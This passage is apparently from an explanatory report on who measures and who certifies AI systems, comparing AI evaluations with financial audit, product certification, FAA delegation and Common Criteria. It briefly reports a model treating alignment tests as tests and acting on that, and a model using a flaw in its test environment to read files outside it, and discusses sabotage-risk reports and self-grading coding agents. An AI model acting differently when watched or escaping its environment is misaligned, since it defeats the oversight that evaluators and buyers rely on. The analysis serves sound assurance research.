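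Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that, besides its tuned entry on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard (now LM Arena), Meta had privately tried 27 model variants there before it launched Llama 4. The voters were strangers to Meta, so the grading was independent. The problem was that Meta could choose which score to publish, like the developer that submits only its best test run. If 27 variants are equally good, the best score will be about two standard errors too high by luck alone. The note on access for a public leaderboard should therefore include how many private attempts the developer had.

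#### New questions from the same vendor

Testers often hold back some questions so that nobody can tune a system to them. This prevents one kind of cheating but does not bring in another party. The ProofAgent Index, for example, is a score for whether an AI agent (a system that takes actions, such as using software tools, on someone's behalf) is ready for use. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) tests the index on twelve setups in healthcare and finance. For each one, the company's software runs 25 exchanges to compute the score and then 10 new exchanges to see whether the agent fails. Bousetouane, who works at ProofAgent.ai, reasons that this avoids direct circularity because the score and the outcome come from different questions.

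That is true of the questions, but the same software generated both sets, based on the same assumptions about what a dangerous situation looks like, and the same AI grader marked both. If the grader can't detect some kind of error, both the score and the test of the score will miss it. The grader's internal vote also comes from one source, since the three "personas" that debate each result run on the same model.

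The headline figure is an AUC of 0.98. AUC is the share of pairs of one failing and one passing setup in which the score ranks the passing one higher, with ties counted as half. Eight setups failed and four passed, which makes 32 pairs. The score ranked 31 correctly and tied on one, so the AUC is 31.5 ÷ 32 = 0.98. With so few setups, simple rules do just as well. All four that passed combined a mid-sized or strong model with full instructions and controls, and none of the other eight did, so those two facts about each setup are enough to sort all twelve without running the software, although such a rule is easier to find after seeing the results. A more informative test would have an independent group write the ten exam exchanges and grade them by hand.

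#### AI grading AI

Developers produce more test transcripts than people can read, so they give much of the grading to AI models. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), each transcript from the alignment tests for Mythos 5.2 is examined by an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 10. The judge scores, among other things, whether the model treated the situation as a test and acted on that. Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for its model Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the wording leaves unclear what the 43% measures.

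The map treats the judge as a tool that someone chose, so it is useful to record which company made the model, who wrote the scale, and how many transcripts a person has also graded. The model's origin matters because language models favor their own output when they act as judges, according to earlier research cited in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026). Even a fairly small bias can change the result. If 1.2% of the chatbot's replies are truly dangerous and a lenient judge overlooks one in five of those, the measured rate is 0.96% and the chatbot passes.

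A judge model from another company avoids the bias towards its own family but not the shared mistakes, since models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. People have to grade some of the replies, and should include ones the judge passed, because those contain a lenient judge's errors. If 1.2% of replies are dangerous and the judge misses a fifth of them, only about one passed reply in 400 is dangerous, so a person would have to read a great many at random to find a few. Picking passed replies on risky subjects, such as children's doses, is more efficient.

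A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software from a description, typically writes a program, writes tests for it, fixes what fails and reports that the work is ready. The agent's name then belongs in every box on the map before the decision. If nobody reads further than "all tests passed", it belongs in the decision box too.

### A proposed remedy for software written by AI

Sion and April propose dividing the work among three roles to break this loop. A *builder* agent writes the program. A *verifier* gathers evidence on whether the program meets the specification, but may not repair it, because a verifier that makes repairs becomes a second builder. A *human* approves a list of what the verifier must demonstrate before the work begins, and decides at the end whether the evidence is good enough. The builder's tests never count as evidence on their own.

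The verifier writes tests from the specification alone and freezes them before it can read the code and add more tests. When a test fails, the builder learns the input, what the program did and which guarantee it broke, but never sees the test itself, so it cannot tune the program to pass.

Sion and April adapt three kinds of independence from a standard for checking critical software:

- **Technical:** the verifier does not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or files, and may run on a different model.
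- **Managerial:** the process that runs the builder cannot start, configure or stop the verifier.
- **Incentive:** the verifier gains nothing when the builder succeeds. This takes the place of financial independence, since an agent has no salary but does have an objective.

They tried the scheme on three small programs, such as a room-booking service, into which they or other AI models had planted 46 faults. Over five runs, the builder's own tests caught 85.1% of the faults. A verifier using the same model as the builder, but starting from a fresh conversation, caught 95.4%, which cut the misses by about two thirds. The extra faults it caught tended to be in subtle features that the builder had written correctly but had not thought to test. A verifier from another company caught 85.1%, the same as the builder's own tests, but with only one pair of models it is impossible to tell whether this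 was due to its different origin or its lower ability.

This result does not show that a fresh conversation with the same model is independent enough. The study tested whether a second look finds forgotten tests. It could not test whether two copies of one model misread a specification in the same way, because the builder's programs were correct in all fifteen runs. The evidence on shared error gives reason to expect that two copies will often make the same mistake. Because every program was correct, the study also could not show separation stopping a bad release.

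It did show that correct programs would have failed in 14 of the 15 runs if the decision had followed the verifier's raw tests. The main cause was the testing software that Sion and April wrote, which could not run some of the verifier's tests and counted them as failures. With that software repaired, the number falls to eight, and with all the invalid tests removed, it falls to two. The builder noticed the problem, refused to change its code, and pointed out what was wrong with the tests. So the party under assessment needs a way to dispute a result, provided that somebody else rules on the dispute.

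The three kinds of independence are also useful for checking human arrangements. If the hospital's laboratory writes its own questions but the developer can cancel the test halfway, the laboratory has technical but not managerial independence. In Sion and April's scheme, the human who decides may well work for the company that wants to ship the software. The process then has more steps and more people, but someone inside the company still makes the final decision.

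### What outside measurers do, and say they do not do

The best-known outside testers of advanced models have been careful not to claim that they certify them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from the leading developers, has said that its tests are not "government safety certificates". METR said in earlier years that it had not audited anyone. Help Net Security reports that the Institute, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Anthropic itself then rated the risk as low. A reader who sees the three groups named beside the rating could easily think they had agreed to it.

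Developers decide whether outside testers get access to a model, and they can change that decision between releases. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of the Institute's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. It had also paused some outside cybersecurity tests after an incident during the Institute's work with earlier models, and had tightened its security. There may have been good reasons for both steps. Still, a buyer comparing the two models should include a government tester on the map for 5.2 but not on the map for 5.1.

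The most complete public record of such an arrangement is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio received access to the model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI advised SecureBio on how to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods and reviewed its work against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its own summary fifteen days later, on 2 December.

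In this case the testing changed the product. SecureBio tried a version with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, to see whether the model itself would refuse dangerous requests. On one test it refused only 2.1%, while earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. Versions with all safeguards on had refused throughout. OpenAI was still the only decision-maker, but the repair depended on a competent outsider having access early enough for OpenAI to act, and a public certificate could have added little to that.

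Outside findings often reach the public through the developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on evaluations by two testing organisations, the UK Institute and Apollo Research, with less than a page on Apollo's work. The developer may also decide how serious a finding is. When an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it, Anthropic disclosed the incident and rated its severity as low. The map would list the partner as running the test and Anthropic as grading the finding.

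Even a tester that publishes its own report may need the developer's approval. METR opened its report on OpenAI's GPT-5 with a note that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR added that this was not true of any other report on its website. Because METR disclosed this, readers know that the report gives METR's view only as far as OpenAI allowed METR to publish it. Without such a note, readers can't tell whether the developer had to approve a report.

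Reviewing a developer's written argument is different from testing its model. METR reviewed a pilot report that Anthropic wrote in 2025 on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. Anthropic has since written a similar report on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. It says there that it removed some text from the public version, that its internal Stress-Testing Team and other technical staff can see the removed text, and that some outside reviewers will too. It asks all of them to comment on whether the removals are appropriate. This addresses one worry well, that a company might hide embarrassing passages. But Anthropic still wrote the argument, chose the reviewers and will decide what to do with their comments. A reviewer who works only from the report also takes Anthropic's measurements as given, however frank the unredacted text is.

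When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, neither company built, ran or graded the tests of its own models, which is rare. Each company still controlled access to its own models, though, and neither had criteria for the other to meet. The models were already on sale, so nobody had a release decision to make.

Some outside reviewers examine only a developer's documents. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how open and checkable the reporting is and was not meant to evaluate the models. Such a review relies on the developer's own account, so it cannot support a claim that a model is safe. A buyer can use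 it to find which checks the developer has not documented and ask about those before signing.

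## How financial audit separates accounts, audit and inspection

Investors in a listed company are in a similar position to the hospital. The company calculates its own profits and debts, and hardly any investor could check the figures alone. Accountants have dealt with this problem for far longer than AI testers have, and have sometimes failed badly. The main American rules are in *Public Law 107–204* (2002), better known as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the U.S. Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed.

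### From the company's books to the inspector

Management keeps the books and prepares the accounts. The chief executive and the finance chief must then sign a statement that they have reviewed the report, that as far as they know it contains no material untruth, and that it fairly presents the company's finances. Congress calls this certifying, but in ISO/IEC's terms it is a company's declaration about its own product. The statement is still useful because the two executives can no longer claim that they never read the accounts.

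In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body separate from both management and the auditor, writes the accounting rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, recognises them. Congress required that most trustees of such a body have had no ties to an audit firm for at least two years. Listed companies fund the board through a compulsory fee proportional to their market value, so a company that dislikes a rule cannot withhold its share. For the chatbot, the equivalent would be a body, separate from both the developer and the laboratory, that had defined "dangerous advice" before anyone ran a test.

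The audit committee, made up of company directors, appoints the auditor, sets its fee, oversees its work and settles its disagreements with management. Committee members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company, but the company still pays the auditor's fee.

The auditor gathers its own evidence by sampling invoices, writing to the company's banks and attending stock counts. It then signs an opinion on whether the accounts fairly present the company's position under the rules. It must keep its working papers for at least seven years so that others can retrace what it did. A second partner who did not run the audit must review and approve the opinion before the firm issues it. That partner usually belongs to the same firm, uses the same methods and shares in the same profits, and so is better placed to catch mistakes than to resist pressure from a valuable client.

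The last link is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the same Act. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose which audits to look at. The board publishes a report on each firm, but criticisms of the firm's quality controls stay private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. A firm can object to a draft report and then ask the SEC to review the final one. The SEC also approves the board's rules and budget and can remove its members.

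### Rules against self-review

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics that much of the profession follows. The code lists five threats to an auditor's judgment: self-interest, self-review, advocacy for the client, familiarity and intimidation. A self-review threat arises when auditors rely on a judgment that they or their colleagues made earlier, and so may not examine it properly. For listed companies and other clients of public importance, the code forbids any additional service that might create this threat.

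Under the SEC's own independence rule, Rule 2-01, the general test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor could not be impartial. In applying it, the SEC looks at whether the auditor would share an interest with the client or have a conflicting one, audit its own work, act as management, or act as the client's advocate.

General tests leave room for argument, so Congress added a list. Under section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a firm may not sell the following services to a company while auditing it:

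- bookkeeping
- designing or installing financial information systems
- appraisals and valuations
- actuarial work
- outsourced internal audit
- management functions or human resources
- brokerage, investment advice or investment banking
- legal and expert services unrelated to the audit

The PCAOB can add to the list. The audit committee has to approve other services, such as tax work, in advance, with an exception for small amounts.

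Valuation shows why the list of banned services exists. Suppose a company buys a competitor and pays its audit firm to value the competitor's customer list. The firm values it at $200 million, that figure goes into the accounts, and the firm's audit team then has to test it. If the figure is too high, the team must tell the client that the firm's paid work was wrong, and the firm may have to compensate the client. Even an honest team could miss the error, because it would probably use the same valuation model and the same assumptions about how long customers stay. The ban therefore guards against shared errors as well as conflicts of interest. The SEC's rule makes an exception where it is reasonable to conclude that the results of the service will not be audited.

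To limit familiarity between auditors and clients, the lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave a client's audit after five consecutive years. Congress ordered only a study of whether companies should have to change audit firms, while the European Union normally requires listed companies to do so after ten years. Under a cooling-off rule, a firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or senior finance officers worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year. *Frontier AI Auditing* would apply cooling-off periods to moves in both directions between AI developers and their auditors. This could be difficult in AI, where developers and their testers hire from the same small pool of people.

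### The auditor also measures

Auditors can still measure under these rules, and they count, sample and recalculate all the time, as a list of the five jobs in an assurance chain shows.

| Job | Who does it for a US listed company |
|---|---|
| Setting the criteria | The accounting standards board, which the SEC recognises |
| Measuring | Management, and then the auditor |
| Reviewing the evidence | The auditor, and then the second partner |
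| Deciding | The audit firm, which signs the opinion |
| Overseeing the decider | The PCAOB, under the SEC |

The audit firm takes part in three of the five jobs, but it may not judge accounts that it helped to prepare. Financial audit is looser than the principle that whoever measures should not certify, because the same firm tests the accounts and signs the opinion. Two things make up for this. Management has already produced a figure, so the auditor's tests are a second measurement, and other people then inspect the auditor's work.

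Accountants also apply this structure to subjects other than financial accounts, using ISAE 3000, an international standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that people working on AI should use it and stop inventing their own rules for independence and reporting. Brown's company, BABL AI, audits algorithms, so it would benefit if they did. The standard distinguishes five parties. In the chatbot case, the *responsible party* is the developer. The *measurer* is whoever tests the chatbot against the criteria, which may be the developer or a specialist laboratory. The *engaging party* commissions the work, the *practitioner* gives the independent conclusion, and the *intended users* include the hospital. One organisation can have more than one of these roles, but the practitioner must be independent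 of the responsible party.

There are two ways to arrange the testing. In an attestation engagement, someone else measures and the practitioner checks the result. For example, the developer reports 0.6% and the practitioner examines how the developer got that number. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring. Here, the practitioner would put the questions to the chatbot, grade the replies and sign the conclusion. The standard's detailed requirements are written for attestation, and practitioners adapt them for direct engagements.

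Financial audit therefore offers a precedent for an AI evaluator that both tests and signs, but only if the evaluator had no hand in what it is judging. A laboratory that sold the developer its question set and grading software cannot give an independent opinion on the 0.6% result they produced. Advice is a subtler problem. When SecureBio found that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused few dangerous biology requests, it reported the problem and OpenAI fixed it. A financial auditor may also report a problem for the client to fix. If SecureBio had designed the fix and later signed a certificate, it would have been judging its own work. Sion and April bar a verifier from fixing the program for the same reason.

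The direct form also loses the safeguard of comparing two figures. If the developer reports 0.6% and the practitioner's sample gives 1.4%, both have to explain the gap. A direct engagement produces only one figure, so a lenient grader's mistake enters the certificate unless a reviewer or inspector finds it. Financial auditors have a compulsory second partner and a public inspector to check their work. AI evaluators generally have neither, so one that copies only the direct engagement has much weaker protection than an auditor. At a minimum, someone outside the testing team should regrade some of the replies before anyone signs.

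### Enron and Wirecard

In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also done some of Enron's internal auditing, and it charged $5.7 million for advice on some of the partnerships through which Enron kept debts and losses out of its accounts. It then audited accounts that depended on how Enron treated those partnerships. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save Andersen.

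The $25 million fee for the audit alone gave Andersen a good reason to keep Enron happy, so the fees do not prove that consulting corrupted the audit. Section 201 leaves that incentive in place. Andersen's internal review did not help much either. Early in 2001 Carl Bass, a partner in the Andersen group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen took him off the Enron account.

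A ban on consulting would not have prevented the failure of Wirecard, a German payments company. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it had reported in Philippine bank accounts probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency within days. EY had audited the company for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about money that Wirecard said was there, and had relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. This was circular validation because the check led through the trustee back to the company, even though EY was a separate firm and had gathered what looked like outside evidence. Germany's audit regulator fined EY in 2023 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years.

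AI testers face a similar problem when a laboratory sends its questions to the chatbot through the developer's servers, because the laboratory has only the developer's word for which version replied. To avoid relying on that, it would need some way to confirm the version itself, or to run the questions on the copy that the hospital uses.

### What the inspectors find

Scandals show how audits can fail, but not how often. The PCAOB's inspections provide something closer to a rate. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A deficiency", meaning that the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. According to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026), inspectors examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms that year.

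| Firms | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The four largest US firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six US firms in global networks, including those four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
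| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

The 8% figure is probably higher than the rate across all audits by the four largest firms, because inspectors choose most of the audits they review for looking risky (Thomson Reuters, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*). The PCAOB (2026), which found deficiencies in three of the 64 Deloitte audits it reviewed, cautions that a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the accounts are materially wrong. A Part I.A deficiency means that the signer had not done enough work to know whether the certificate was right. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit profession's own body, adds in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the findings are not meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

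George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, estimates in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the fall from 20% to 8% had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of being luck. If earlier trends had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. Kramer suspects that the inspection became softer, not that the firms improved so much in one year. The board dated last year's four reports on the same day, but this year's are spread over nine weeks, and EY's, with the steepest improvement, came last. Kramer guesses that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings that its staff had proposed. The process is confidential, and he admits that his argument piles one speculation on another.

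The other rows of the table weaken the suggestion that the board favored the most powerful firms, because rates also fell steeply at small American firms. But softer inspections across the board's whole program would produce the same pattern. International figures slightly support Kramer's doubts. Audit regulators worldwide have reported problems in a growing share of inspected audits since 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, although inspections in different countries may not be comparable. The PCAOB's chairman says its staff are still working out what caused the improvement.

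The deficiency rate cannot settle this question, since the inspector chooses the sample, grades it and publishes the result. Researchers have looked for evidence that the inspector does not control. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors were open to inspection with those whose auditors were not, because some countries refused to let the board's inspectors in. Companies whose auditors could be inspected received more warnings that they might not survive, reported more weaknesses in their controls and showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. There was no such difference before inspections began. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings surprises once inspections had started, which suggests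 that investors trusted the numbers more. Both studies support having an inspector, but they cannot show whether the inspector of 2026 is as strict as the one they studied.

### The inspector's position in 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. It appointed Demetrios Logothetis as chairman, who had spent forty years at EY, one of the firms the board inspects (SEC, 2026). For 2026 the SEC approved a budget of $362.1 million for the board, down 9.4% (SEC, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the board's disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and its penalties halved to about $17.6 million.

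Some of the board's plans would make it rely more on the firms it checks. Logothetis wants inspectors to use each firm's internal assessments to decide which clients and accounts to examine, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This could produce more inspections, and a firm probably knows where its risks are. But if a firm overlooks a problem or plays it down, inspectors would be less likely to look there. The board has also proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, expects that inspections centred on quality control may be tougher on firms, according to Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026).

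The independence rules are also under review. Hohl has said that the SEC will not propose changes before 2027 and has denied that it wants to weaken the rules. Meanwhile, the SEC is setting up its own group to pursue audit failures. Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group* presents the group partly as a response to the PCAOB's reduced resources.

Large listed companies need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls as well as on their accounts. Under a separate SEC proposal, about 81% of reporting companies would not need the opinion on controls, though together they have only 6.5% of the market's publicly traded value, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*. Investors in those companies would have only management's own assessment of the controls. Concentrating outside checks where most of the money is makes sense for investors,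 who can lose only what they invested. It would work less well for AI, because a small developer's chatbot can recommend the wrong dose to a patient as easily as a large developer's can.

### The same form for platforms and software

The European Union already applies this kind of audit to algorithms. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit every year. The audits cover, among other things, the systems that recommend and moderate content. The independence rules resemble those for financial auditors. An auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

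The European Commission modeled its audit method on ISAE 3000 and asked for reasonable assurance, the higher of the standard's two levels. Reasonable assurance requires the auditor to state a positive opinion that the platform complies. Under limited assurance, the lower level, the auditor says only that nothing came to its attention to suggest the platform does not comply. Brown, whose company had pressed the Commission to use the standard, considers the result a success for the framework. The large accounting firms could handle the procedural questions, such as whether a platform had assessed its risks and followed its own policies.

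The audit firms struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved, because there were hardly any criteria for it. Each firm worked from the text of the law and added benchmarks of its own. A firm that does this helps to set the pass mark, tests against it and signs, and two firms could reach opposite verdicts on the same recommendation system without either making a mistake. Financial audit prevents this by having a separate board set the standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors of advanced AI define their own metrics and criteria instead of accepting the company's. That would take control away from the developer, but it would give the auditor a power that financial auditors do not have. ISAE 3000 does require criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the practitioner must show that they are when no recognised body has issued them. The auditor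 is still the first to judge its own criteria, so they should at least be public before the testing starts.

Software companies have a related arrangement called SOC 2. It is an accountant's report on how well a company that handles other people's data controls its security and, if the company chooses, matters such as privacy and availability. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants writes the criteria, and only licensed accounting firms may issue the reports. Many companies prepare for the examination with software that connects to their systems, collects evidence and matches it to the criteria.

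In 2026 some vendors of such software reportedly began to claim that they could "perform" the audit on their own platforms. Wisnieski (2026) replies in *SOC 2 Isn’t A Software Feature, It’s An Independent Attestation* that software can gather evidence but cannot issue an opinion. Wisnieski's firm sells these audits and the article names no vendor, so it is unclear how many vendors made the claim or exactly what they offered. The objection is still sound, because a vendor whose product set up a customer's controls and collected the evidence would be judging its own work, like a bookkeeper who audits the books. A licensed accountant's signature does not solve this if the accountant reads only what the vendor's software collected. The accountant has to get some evidence directly from the customer's systems, just as EY should have gotten evidence directly from Wirecard's bank.

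The chatbot's developer may well offer the hospital a SOC 2 report. The hospital should ask for it because it concerns the controls that protect patients' data, but an accountant can give a clean opinion on those controls without asking the chatbot any medical questions.

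## Choosing how far apart the measurer and the certifier should be

An accounting firm can both test a company's controls and sign the opinion on them, so financial audit keeps measurement and certification close together. Other industries separate them more, and at the far end a private laboratory runs the tests and a government agency signs the certificate. More separation rules out some ways a certificate can go wrong, but it takes time and money, and the certifier may understand the tests less well.

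| How far apart | A real regime | What it guards against | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people in one body | Product certifiers under ISO/IEC 17065 | One person signing off their own test | Colleagues share methods, training and customers | A second qualified person |
| Different units of one organisation | Boeing employees who approve designs for the US aviation regulator | Pressure from the project team | Pressure from the managers above both units | Separate managers and reporting lines |
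| Different organisations | Security laboratories and certifiers under Common Criteria | A shared employer's wish for a pass | Vendors pick lenient laboratories, and both bodies apply the same flawed criteria | Handing over the evidence, and expertise in two places |
| A public certifier | US voting machines and cryptographic modules | The certifier's need to win customers | Too few staff, so work piles up or goes back to industry | Queues and public money |

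A buyer also has to know how independent the measurer and the certifier are of the developer, since both could be departments of the developer in different cities that answer to the same chief executive.

### Different people in one body

Firms that certify products such as electrical appliances usually follow ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. The *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021) from IAS, an American accreditation body, sets out the standard clause by clause. In the *evaluation*, staff test or inspect the product and document the results. In the *review*, someone examines all the evidence. In the *decision*, the firm grants or refuses the certificate. Nobody who took part in the evaluation may review or decide, but one person may do both, and one firm may do all three.

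For the hospital's chatbot, one employee of a certification firm could run the 1,000 questions and grade the replies, and a colleague could read the file and sign the certificate. The colleague has no pride in the test and may well ask why it has no questions about children's doses. But the two probably share training and grading software, so they will often make the same mistakes, and both know that refusing certification would disappoint a customer.

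Other clauses bar the whole firm from designing, making, installing or maintaining what it certifies, and from advising the client on doing so. The firm also needs a standing mechanism, often a committee, to oversee its impartiality. The firm's own people count as a single interest on the committee and may not predominate. If top managers ignore the committee's input, it may inform the authorities or the accreditor.

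The rules on who does the testing are looser than many buyers would expect. The firm may outsource tests even to the client's own laboratory, if it manages the work so as to give confidence in the results and keeps records to justify that confidence. It may also use results from before the client applied, if it takes responsibility for them. A certificate issued under these rules could therefore rest on the developer's own figure of 0.6%, so the hospital should ask who ran the tests. A revision of the standard reached its final draft in 2026. The changes listed by DIN (2026), the German standards institute, mostly concern definitions, references and the handling of risks, so these rules will probably remain.

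Certifiers of management systems, the procedures by which a company runs its work, follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which also requires that different people carry out the audit and decide on the certificate. *Question 34.4 Conflicts of Interest* (2017), from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, describes a case that this rule doesn't cover. A sales agent, Mr. Smith, earns €100 for each new client and another €500 if the client keeps its certificate through the first cycle. The certifier then sends him to audit a client he signed up. No clause specifically forbids a salesman to audit, and someone else could still make the decision. European Accreditation answers that the general rules on conflicts of interest bar him from auditing clients he introduced, because his pay depends on the outcome, but not necessarily from auditing others.

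A further clause addresses the risk that certifiers will vouch for each other. According to UKAS, the British accreditation body, a certifier of management systems may not certify another such certifier's quality management system.

The standard for laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, applies to all organisations that perform laboratory activities (IEC, 2017), including a laboratory inside an AI developer. It doesn't require a laboratory to say whether a product passed. If the customer wants a verdict, the laboratory must define a decision rule, which sets how measurement uncertainty is taken into account, and must normally agree the rule with the customer, according to the clause quoted in European Accreditation's *42.2 Question on Statements of Conformity*. The customer is often the developer, who would naturally prefer a rule that ignores the uncertainty.

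If the client doesn't ask for a verdict, the laboratory reports its result with enough information for the client to judge it. European Accreditation's *47.1 Question on 7.8.6 Reporting statements of conformity for accredited laboratories* treats even a result in green letters or red highlighting as a verdict, so all the rules for verdicts apply to it. A "pass" on a laboratory report is still the opinion of the party that ran the test, so the hospital should not read it as a certificate.

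### Different units of one company

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part itself. Its Organization Designation Authorization program lets a manufacturer set up a unit of its own employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf. At Boeing, one group of employees designs and tests a system, and an "authorized representative" in the unit, also a Boeing employee, determines whether it complies.

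*How the FAA Ceded Aviation Safety Oversight to Boeing*, by the watchdog group POGO, quotes a 2015 finding by the Transportation Department's inspector general that one manufacturer approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. By 2018 Boeing was certifying 96% of its own work, an FAA official told the New York Times. These percentages don't show how important each decision was, and one serious mistake could outweigh all the routine approvals.

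Boeing's 737 MAX had flight software called MCAS that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, blames Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". According to AirInsight, which covers the aviation industry, several authorized representatives at Boeing failed to pass on important safety information to the FAA, and in some instances a representative had raised concerns inside the company.

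The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the representatives who answered, 39% had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey shows that many of the people acting for the regulator felt they were still working for Boeing. It does not measure how many problems stayed hidden, because people who worry about reporting a problem may still report it.

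The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the unit's structure did not ensure that its members were adequately independent. Congress had already responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. Congress kept delegation, but the FAA must now approve the individual members of these units, and managers who interfere with them risk civil penalties.

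The reform has helped but has not solved the problem. An expert panel that the act required reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and how they ranked staff for furloughs. Later that year, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the FAA still had trouble dealing with allegations of undue pressure, this time in Boeing's manufacturing.

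Delegation has a better record than these cases alone suggest. According to FAA figures cited by the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, deaths per passenger in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018. The FAA delegated work to industry throughout that time. Other things, such as better engines and training, may explain much of the drop, but delegation was at least compatible with great safety. An AI developer's internal audit team is like Boeing's unit, but with no regulator above it. It can catch many mistakes, but it is a weak defense when the company's leaders badly want to release a product.

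### Different organisations

Common Criteria is an international standard for judging the security of IT products such as smart cards and firewalls. The vendor hires an accredited commercial laboratory to evaluate its product, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. In the United States, the laboratory must also accept government staff on selected evaluations. Participating countries recognise one another's certificates within agreed limits, so the vendor doesn't have to repeat the evaluation in every market.

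Under Common Criteria, the laboratory that evaluates a product cannot certify it, and the certifier can compare the work of several laboratories. But vendors choose the laboratory, and the security researcher Ross Anderson and colleagues argued that vendors will tend to choose a lenient one. In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Anderson showed how a thief with simple tools could collect card details and PINs from two widely used British payment terminals. The industry had described the terminals as evaluated under Common Criteria, but the British certification body had not certified them. The evaluation had taken place without the certifier, and few shopkeepers could have told the "evaluated" label from a certificate. The case is strong evidence about those terminals, but it does not show how often laboratories are lenient.

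A later failure got past the certifiers as well. In 2017 researchers led by a group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic published ROCA, a flaw in chips made by the German company Infineon. The chips created secret keys from two large prime numbers, and to find primes faster they built each one to a pattern:

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

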